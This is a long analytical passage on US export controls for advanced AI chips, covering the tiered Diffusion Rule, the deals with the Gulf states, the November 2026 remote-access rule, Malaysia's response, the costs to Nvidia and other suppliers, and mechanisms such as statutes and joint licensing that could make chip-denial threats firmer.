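The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the aim as making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

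| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany | almost unlimited |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, Poland and the Gulf states | a national cap of about 50,000 chips through 2027, with ways to get more |
| Third | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | almost none |

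The cap was measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training large models. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year didn't count towards it, and a government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

Companies could also apply for trusted status. A trusted company based in a first-tier country could place up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any single second-tier country, and up to 25 percent in all of them together. A company with a million chips could put 70,000 in India, for example, and they would not count toward India's cap. A company based in a second-tier country could apply for permission to buy about 320,000 chips over two years.

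*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as giving access to those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". In practice, these mitigations were mostly measures against theft and diversion, such as cybersecurity, staff vetting and less reliance on Chinese suppliers. A company could meet them without testing its models for dangerous abilities.

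The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's permission, so BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) treated sending them abroad much like shipping a chip. The control applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and whose weights were private, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

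The AI Diffusion Rule came closest of the American schemes to a club with graded benefits, because a government that aligned itself with Washington could get more chips. But there was no published test for entering the first tier. The rule also put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the second tier and the rest, including France and Germany, in the first, although all 27 share a single market.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, and Kharon reports that the agency also blamed it for harming relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The formal repeal took another eighteen months. Nobody enforced the quotas, so there is no evidence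 on whether second-tier governments would have accepted them.

BIS issued new guidance at the same time, warning that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world could breach American controls. In the opening section's formula, BIS was trying to reduce s, the share of withheld chips that a country could replace. A few days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement.

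### The bargains with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

While abandoning the quotas, the administration began negotiating with individual governments. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. The framework provided for an Emirati data-centre campus of up to 5 gigawatts, with American cloud companies among its main users. The UAE promised to prevent the diversion of chips and to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home.

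Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. He also raised the kingdom's pledge of investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then let Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, and G42, its Emirati counterpart, each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A Blackwell chip has roughly two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so each company's allowance equaled about 88,000 H100s, more than the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country.

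Both companies also moved away from Chinese suppliers. G42 had begun removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and therefore before the Trump administration's deal. Humain's chief executive has said the company won't buy from Huawei.

The UAE's terms improved again in July 2026, when BIS announced in *News and Updates* that the Emirati government and certain companies could receive AI chips and servers without a licence. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to preventing diversion and its renewed promise of matching investment.

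The United States gives up little in this kind of bargain, because American companies sell the chips and the buyer invests in the United States. The bargain is less useful for building a common standard, because each government negotiates its own terms, offering partly money and military cooperation that smaller or poorer countries can't match.

### Exports, Pax Silica and a withdrawn draft

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, offers access on a larger scale. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security tools and applications, and the government helps them find customers and financing abroad. Countries that decline face no penalty. But a government that runs its public services on an American package will find it harder to switch later, so the programme could strengthen any future threat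 to withdraw access.

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a declaration on secure supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and AI infrastructure. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign. Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026, and India in February. The declaration is voluntary and concerns dependence on unreliable suppliers, so a government can sign it without changing how it regulates AI developers.

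In March 2026, press reports described a Commerce Department draft that would have applied the Gulf model to much of the world. For the largest purchases, of 200,000 chips or more, the draft would have required the buyer's government to invest in American AI or give security guarantees. The department withdrew it about a week later.

Chinese companies got around the ban on buying the best chips by renting them, which appeared legal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. A 2023 rule had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't specify whether that included renting. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*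 (2026) reports that guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences. It was still unclear whether the licence requirement covered Chinese companies that rented chips from others.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The administration resisted new restrictions until a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, which denies breaking the law. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips at more than $4.8 billion over two years.

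The new rule appeared on 16 November and took effect three days later. BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will rent "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a centre starts serving such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence. Existing providers have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get one or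 "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA (2026) quotes from TechCrunch. Those chips would need more than four years at full speed to perform the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A Chinese company that stays below the 12 million threshold can still run models or train small ones, but it can't train a leading model quickly enough to be useful.

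The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so splitting work between sites that operate as one system doesn't avoid the threshold. The rule also covers access through intermediaries. Suppliers must ask for evidence of who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the centre refuses, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, is exempt.

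The second part requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". About 40 countries already faced such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). In the five new countries, companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore import chips to Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

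The rule also includes threats against governments. Commerce says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider "import restrictions", new licence requirements, a lower status in the export-control system and penalties on individual companies. Import restrictions would bring American chip policy closer to Nordhaus's uniform tariff, because they could hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI. But the rule's summary doesn't define tolerating evasion or specify the size of the restrictions, so a government can't easily estimate what it risks.

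The condition for lifting the licence requirement is also vague. BIS will judge each licence for the five countries partly on how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement. Governments therefore have a reason to improve both, but no assurance that doing so will end the requirement. Signing Pax Silica has not protected countries from American controls either, since Singapore, a signatory, is one of the five. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the UAE needs licences for transactions outside a group of approved entities, and that new restrictions on chip designers will immediately disrupt Israeli companies that lack prior approval.

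BIS gave companies a further reason for distrust by claiming that the 2023 rule had always covered some renting, including cases in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advised companies that had broken the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable". They raise k, the opening section's term for how likely a target thinks it is to be penalised even after it does what the members ask.

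### How Malaysia responded

Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, chose to comply almost at once. On 12 November, before the rule appeared, its trade minister was already considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Two days after the rule came out, he said operators should follow it. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that he also said Malaysia had seen no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips illegally, and that "we cannot simply accuse". Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had explained the requirements.

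Complying cost Malaysia less than refusing would have, though refusing would not have been enormously expensive. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could reduce 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is about RM4 billion in an economy of roughly RM2 trillion. The government had approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026. The second finance minister said that most of the large cloud operators in Malaysia were Western and used the capacity mainly for themselves.

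Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, rents them all for $2 an hour each, and earns about $175 million a year. One Chinese customer rents 2,000 of them, which is well above the threshold. Without a licence, the operator must take back about 1,250 chips, which earn $22 million a year, to get below it, and can then rent them to someone else. If it keeps renting all 2,000 to the customer, it may be unable to buy new chips at all. The owner of a centre with mostly Chinese customers faces a much harder decision and may prefer to install Chinese chips.

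The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysia's planned disclosure rules will require data centre operators to declare only the chips that American export controls cover. This would in effect write an American list into Malaysian regulations, which is a form of recruitment. But the Malaysian and American governments would learn less about data centres that run on Huawei chips.

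Malaysia's government also didn't know which data centres had Chinese customers. Operators had never had to disclose this, and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some provide only the building, power and cooling, and may not know who ultimately uses the chips. A broader data-centre bill isn't due in parliament until 2027. Malaysia could therefore be accused of tolerating evasion it had no way to detect, which gives it a strong reason to collect the data.

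On 1 December, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the US chip export rule for American companies but rejected restrictions on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). If that means protecting Chinese-owned data centres, Malaysia and Washington will soon disagree, because the American rule depends on who owns the customers.

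### Access to models

The November rule abolished the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Most foreign users never receive the weights anyway, because they send requests to a developer's servers and get back answers. The developer therefore decides who may use its best models unless its government intervenes.

In September 2025 the American company Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from countries where it doesn't sell its Claude models, such as China, even if they operated elsewhere. Such a company could regain access only by changing its owners, whatever it did about safety. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model off general sale because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. The partners it named at launch were all American, so a foreign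 bank or ministry that wanted the same protection depended on a private company's decision.

The American government can still restrict models indirectly. Holland & Knight explains that the new rule covers data centres whose non-Chinese customers train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. A Singapore software company could therefore trigger the licence requirement by selling a Chinese client access to a model it runs on rented chips.

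Model access gives a supplier leverage that chips don't, because the supplier can withdraw it overnight, whereas a country keeps the chips it has already bought. Suppliers can withdraw rented computing power just as quickly, though customers may try to secure it in advance. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve capacity in overseas data centres before the November rule arrived. Withdrawing model access is less effective when open-weight models are good enough, since anyone can download one, including a Chinese one, and run it without permission. These models would cancel much of the penalty for ordinary office work. The threat is stronger for tasks that need the best models, such as finding software flaws before attackers do.

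### What Washington got in return

The clearest gains for the United States were in security and investment. The UAE accepted controls on chip diversion and promised matching investment in American data centres. Humain and G42 agreed to security and reporting requirements. Malaysia has pledged to tell its data-centre operators not to serve companies on the American blacklist and is preparing new disclosure rules.

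The effect of American conditions on countries' use of Chinese suppliers is less certain. G42 and Humain have turned away from Huawei, and Malaysia withdrew its announcement about Huawei's chips. But those chips were scarce and less capable, so governments may have avoided them anyway. If Chinese chips improve, the American threat to withhold chips will weaken, while the November rule gives data centres with Chinese customers a reason to buy Chinese ones.

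None of these bargains appears to include a commitment on AI safety. Under the November rule, a company in Singapore could obtain a licence and train a dangerous model for its own use without having to test it first. A Chinese developer that passed the strictest safety tests would still need a licence, because the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters. Some of the controls do reduce danger, because denying computing power to hostile countries makes it harder for their governments to build AI for weapons or cyberattacks. That protection would disappear if those countries made enough chips of their own.

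The United States could probably have asked for more. Few of the countries that host data centres train leading models, so they would give up little by promising to require safety tests for any very large training run on their territory. The Gulf states have more ambitious AI companies and would want more in return.

Each condition the United States attaches to chip access reduces its leverage to demand others, so demands for investment leave less room for demands about safety. Suppose a country would lose 14 units of value without access to the chips, after allowing for what it can buy elsewhere. If it already gives up 9 through investment pledges, security rules and lost Chinese customers, it will accept a safety condition only if that means giving up less than 5 more.

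The November rule creates some of the tools that an AI agreement would need. The monthly reports for the five countries must name the buyer and its ultimate parent, the destination, the type and number of chips, and their TPP. Data centres must know who their customers are, and BIS has a working definition of when separate sites count as one. Inspectors could use the same information to look for unreported training runs. For now, the reports go only to the American government, and a country that doubted its motives would have little reason to accept them as proof that others were complying.

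## What chip restrictions on China cost the countries and firms that impose them

A government that withholds chips makes its own companies give up sales and collects no revenue in return. Members of Nordhaus's climate club would collect tariffs from outsiders, which makes their threat easier to believe. The target of a chip ban may instead expect the chipmakers to get it lifted. China has had good reason to expect this since April 2025, because the US government has repeatedly changed which Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy. The cost to Nvidia has been small compared with its growth, but many other American suppliers could not replace the Chinese customers they lost.

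### From the H20 to the H200

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Each time it tightened the rules, Nvidia designed a weaker chip that fell just below the new limit, NBC Los Angeles reported in May 2025. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of one of these chips, the H20, to China without giving Nvidia time to fill pending orders. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chip had no other buyers, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). The company later sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China.

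That summer Huang persuaded Trump to allow the sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Washington published no regulation to set up the payment, and *Nvidia says it's missing out on China sales* (Duffy, 2025) reports that this prevented Nvidia from restarting sales. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reports that in August Nvidia hoped to sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if the obstacles cleared. It sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed the low sales on geopolitics and growing competition in China.

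In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of the H200 to China. The chip has more than six times the computing power of the H20. In January the Commerce Department issued a rule that let it approve sales case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use or take production capacity away from those customers. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

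The government's share also changed from a 15 percent payment to a 25 percent import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to bring them to the United States and pay the tariff before sending them to China. The reason may be that the US Constitution bans taxes on exports, and the 15 percent payment closely resembled one.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to congressional records described in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Few seem to have reached China by July, and in late August Nvidia still left Chinese data-centre processors out of its sales forecast. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If each sold for $25,000, that would be about 96,000 chips, roughly a ninth of the number approved.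 Beijing was restricting imports, and in early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

Huang resigned on 12 November, after reports of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips. American officials suspected her of passing information to Beijing. China denies this, and Huang has said he never believed she was a spy. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced without giving a reason that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, although Washington had approved them.

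None of these decisions depended on what China did about AI safety. The H20 and H200 approvals followed lobbying by Huang, and the halt in shipments followed a scandal. Chinese officials could not have learned from these decisions what Beijing would need to do to keep receiving chips.

The payments also gave Washington a financial reason to keep allowing sales. At $2.4 billion of sales a quarter, a 25 percent charge would raise up to $2.4 billion a year. That is a small sum for the federal government, but taking it suggests to a targeted country that Washington might accept money instead of compliance.

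### What Nvidia lost

Nvidia's accounts show how expensive a sudden ban can be. Figures from Nvidia (2026) imply that the $4.5 billion charge equalled about a tenth of its revenue in the quarter to April 2025. The charge reduced Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from about 71 percent to 60.5 percent. Nvidia also expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, when its revenue was $46.7 billion. China had provided 13 percent of its revenue the year before.

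A year later the loss was hard to see in Nvidia's revenue, which was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Nvidia forecast $108 billion for the next quarter without assuming any sales of data-centre processors in China, and took in $115.8 billion. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecasts $130 billion for the quarter after that, again without assuming any such sales.

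Nvidia could do without China because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. In the climate club section's example, refusing to sell 100 million units at $10 each cost the seller's economy $400 million. If the seller could find other buyers at $9.50, the refusal would cost only $50 million. Nvidia couldn't redirect most of its H20s this way, because it had built them for China and had no warning of the restriction.

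The November 2026 rule on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies could cost more. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 8 to 12 percent of a year's revenue at the rate Nvidia forecasts for the current quarter. Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because the backlog of orders was so large.

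Nvidia's filings suggest why Jefferies' estimate is so much larger than sales of licensed chips. Customers headquartered in China spent $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, about 8 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026), and this can include chips they installed abroad. But that comes to only about $32 billion a year, so Jefferies presumably also expected growth or counted chips that other companies buy to rent to Chinese customers.

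The cost of the threat therefore depends on demand for chips. If spending on data centres fell, Nvidia would have unsold chips and far more reason to press for access to China. A country threatened with restrictions could hold out if it expected such a fall.

### What other American suppliers lost

Few companies have a backlog like Nvidia's. The best evidence on the others is *Securing Technological Leadership*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). They used a database of business relationships to find the American suppliers of Chinese companies and institutions that the Commerce Department had placed on its lists of restricted buyers. Their stock-market sample has 156 suppliers and 250 events between 2010 and 2022.

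The study used earlier trading to estimate how each supplier's share price normally moved with the market and other standard factors. These estimates gave a predicted return for the period from ten days before the government announced a restriction to twenty days after. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one. If the predicted return is 1 percent and the shares fall by 1.5 percent, the abnormal return is −2.5 percent.

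The average supplier lost 2.5 percent of its market value, or $857 million, mostly in the first few days after an announcement. Across 156 suppliers, the losses total about $130 billion. This total reflects how much investors expected more than a decade of announced restrictions to reduce all future profits, so it is not an annual cost.

Crosignani and colleagues also compared the suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industries that sold to China but had no restricted customers. In the three years after a restriction, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent relative to the comparison group. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level, but investment did not fall significantly. Banks also lent them less and charged them more.

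The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list. They may have feared that these customers would resell goods to restricted companies or be listed next. The suppliers did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

The study's comparisons of profit and employment leave out 17 suppliers whose first restriction wasn't the one that hurt their shares most, although including them gives similar, noisier results. Some companies in the comparison group may have picked up business that the suppliers lost, so the cost to the whole country could be smaller than the gap between the two groups. The sample also ends before the boom that let Nvidia sell its chips elsewhere, so the study is a better guide to what a chip ban would cost suppliers in ordinary times than during such a boom.

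### ASML, Tokyo Electron and pressure on allies

The restrictions also moved sales from American companies to foreign ones. Crosignani and colleagues found that restricted Chinese companies began buying from new Chinese suppliers and that their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue. The increase was larger for suppliers in US-allied countries, probably because their products were the closest substitutes for American ones.

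Their main example is ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Chinese companies bought more of its equipment after American controls began, and the Dutch government restricted those sales only after years of American pressure. The government has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China, but did not require licences for some of the next-best ones until September 2023, and widened the requirement a year later. Japan placed controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, which affected Tokyo Electron, its largest equipment maker.

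Both companies kept selling a great deal to China, mostly equipment that the rules still allowed. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 and about two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's in the year to March 2025. Full alignment with American rules would therefore cost each of them a much larger share of its business than Nvidia gave up in 2026, and they would have no say over how long Washington kept the policy.

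The MATCH Act, one of several chip bills before Congress, would press allies to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers and to stop servicing the machines those companies already own. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) names the Netherlands and Japan as the allies lawmakers have in mind. In July 2026, China denounced the chip measures that lawmakers were adding to the annual defence bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

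Congress has threatened an ally's company before. In 1987, after a Toshiba subsidiary sold advanced equipment to the Soviet Union, the Senate voted to bar Toshiba from selling in the United States for at least two years. The company's chairman and president resigned within hours of the vote. Such threats can work on a company that needs American customers. But an AI agreement would need the Dutch and Japanese governments as willing members, and a law that targets them could make them harder to recruit.

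### Should American companies sell to China?

Nvidia's argument for selling to China is about software. Developers who learn to write for its chips tend to keep buying them, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, estimates that half of the world's AI researchers are in China. He argues that if they have to use Chinese chips, they will improve the software for those chips until customers elsewhere want the chips too. He told lawmakers in 2025 that if Nvidia lost these developers, it would be "almost impossible" to get them back. According to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, he also called export controls a "failure" because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent while Chinese competitors gained determination and government support.

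Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data but lack compute, so the United States and its allies should not sell them the one input they can't get elsewhere. Anthropic points out that China's drive to make its own chips began years before the controls, so the controls can't have caused it. It also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It thinks more efficient algorithms won't close the gap, because researchers need compute to discover them. With tighter controls, Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

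Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia profits from the sales and Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. The two companies' figures are compatible, because Chinese chipmakers can take half of a market that export controls have kept small and still make very little compared with Nvidia.

The disagreement is partly about whether selling a chip to China adds to total sales. When factories are running at capacity, each chip sold to China is one that an American or allied customer doesn't get, which supports Anthropic's position. If supply catches up with demand, refusing the sale only reduces total sales, and Nvidia's argument about lost developers is stronger.

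Neither Anthropic's policy nor Nvidia's aims to recruit China to an agreement. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks a large American lead would make them more productive, but its policy of staying ahead sets no conditions for lifting the restrictions. Nvidia's policy would at least leave Washington with chip sales it could threaten to cut off. But carrying out the threat would end the dependence that made it effective, because Chinese developers would then have to switch to other chips.

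### Ways to make the threat firmer

In the opening section's example, a state joins if the penalty for staying out, after alternative supply, exceeds the cost of joining. That assumes the members are certain to impose the penalty. If q is the chance that they will, and k is still the chance that they will keep it in place after the state joins, the condition becomes

(q − k) × P × (1 − s) > J

With the earlier figures, alternative supply reduces the penalty from 14 to 11.2, and joining costs 10. The probabilities below are invented.

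| Who controls the penalty | q | k | Expected saving from joining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A president, freely | 70% | 5% | 7.3 | stays out |
| A law that only Congress can lift | 100% | 15% | 9.5 | stays out |
| A law with a fixed test for lifting it | 100% | 5% | 10.6 | joins |

The most prominent proposal in Washington is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would treat sales of advanced chips more like arms sales and let Congress block licences for countries such as China. In 2025, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Congress dropped another measure that would have given American buyers priority for chips. Weeks later Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that a statute would stop future presidents from trading the controls away.

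The act is part of the defence bill that Congress is negotiating this month, which Trump would find hard to veto because it also funds the armed forces. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, puts the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures will pass at up to 65 percent.

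A power to block chip licences would make refusal more certain, but it would give the target country no way to regain access. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, an American trade law of 1974, shows the danger. It denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. President Clinton found Russia in full compliance in 1994, but Congress did not remove Russia from the law until 2012. A chip statute meant to recruit countries would have to state the rules they must adopt and require the government to resume licences once inspectors confirmed that they had adopted them.

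Members could agree in advance that licences will stop automatically when a specified event occurs. The event has to be easy to establish, so a country's refusal to admit inspectors would work better than a finding that some model is "unsafe". The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism. If a participant complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in 2025 and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful.

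A trigger for chip restrictions would also let companies plan. Nvidia could have made fewer H20s if it had known what would end the sales. But a government that could waive the trigger whenever its exporters complained would be no better off than without one.

Compensating chipmakers for lost sales would weaken their reason to lobby against the penalty, but the amount would be hard to set. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75 percent, Jefferies' estimate of lost sales would mean $33 billion to $47 billion of lost gross profit in a year, while Kress's answer implies that Nvidia would lose nothing. Companies would claim the higher figure, and might increase sales to risky countries to qualify for more compensation.

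Governments could make a narrower, cheaper promise to buy any inventory designed for a market they suddenly close, which would have cost at most $4.5 billion for the H20. Crosignani and colleagues suggest supporting demand at home for the restricted products, which would help suppliers that can't find new customers.

Governments may also need to compensate each other. In the opening example, a member that made all the chips would end up 3 worse off even if the outsider joined. The other four members would gain 12 in total, so each could pay the chipmaking state 1 and leave it better off. But they would have to pay even if the outsider refused to join, because the chipmaking state's losses would continue.

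Suppliers in several countries could license sales jointly, approving or refusing them together, so that no company would lose a customer to a foreign competitor. CEPA's *Export controls the keys to forging a transatlantic tech shield* describes a precedent in the export controls that NATO members and Japan coordinated against the Soviet Union after the Second World War. They did this through a committee called CoCom, in which any member could veto another's request for an exception. The Toshiba sales broke CoCom's rules, so joint licensing still needs each government to police its own companies.

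A similar committee for AI would need to include at least the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which makes most of the specialised memory that AI chips use. Giving each member a veto over sales would make the threat firmer, but a veto over lifting the penalty would let one member keep it in place after the target had complied. The members could therefore require unanimity for exceptions while the penalty lasts and a simple majority to end it. An American president would then have to give up the power to change chip licences on his own, which Trump used for the H20 and the H200.

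## Whether countries denied chips join, wait or build their own supply

Supporters of chip denial expect staying outside an agreement to become more and more damaging until the target country negotiates. Critics expect the target to finance its own chipmakers and draw other excluded countries to its side. Since 2022 China, the main target, has mostly built its own supply, while still buying and renting American chips where it can. But the United States never offered to lift the controls in return for joining an agreement, so we can't tell from China's record whether such an offer would fail. The other evidence comes from countries that the United States and China are both courting, an earlier American ban on satellite exports, and research on sanctions.

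### How denial can use up its own leverage

In the opening section's formula, a state joins if P × (1 − s) is greater than J, where P is the penalty and s is the share of the withheld goods that the state can replace. Supporters of denial emphasise the penalty, while critics argue that denial itself makes s grow. Local chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and the government gains a reason to subsidise them.

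Withholding chips can push a country to join at first, then lose that effect as the country builds its own supply. In the opening example, the penalty stops working once the outsider can replace two sevenths, or about 29 percent, of what the members withhold. Suppose it can replace 10 percent at the start. If that share grows by 3 percentage points a year while the members sell freely, their threat lasts a little over six years. If denial raises the growth to 8 points a year, the threat lasts between two and three years. Members that withhold chips could therefore still succeed if they ask for the target's agreement at once, but after five years of denial the penalty would be too weak.

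A country denied chips can also wait. It can stockpile, rent computing power abroad, buy smuggled chips and hope that the next US president relaxes the rules. A government that has seen the rules change often, as China has, loses little by waiting.

### What Chinese chipmakers can now replace

Chinese buyers received about 2 million AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia supplied 34 percent, or 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei supplied 28 percent, or 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon together supplied another 19 percent. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts the domestic share at more than half.

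The growth in Chinese chips roughly made up for the fall in imports. IDC's figures imply that shipments of graphics processors, the type Nvidia sells, fell by about 350,000, while shipments of other AI chips, nearly all Chinese, rose by about 450,000. Total shipments therefore grew by only about 5 percent in a year when Nvidia's worldwide revenue doubled.

Counting chips also overstates how much China has replaced, because the Chinese chips are weaker. Huawei's 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, four fifths as many as Nvidia's H100 and about a third as many as a Blackwell chip, which Nvidia can't legally sell to China. Even if all 572,000 chips Huawei shipped were 910Cs, their combined computing power would equal that of about 185,000 Blackwells.

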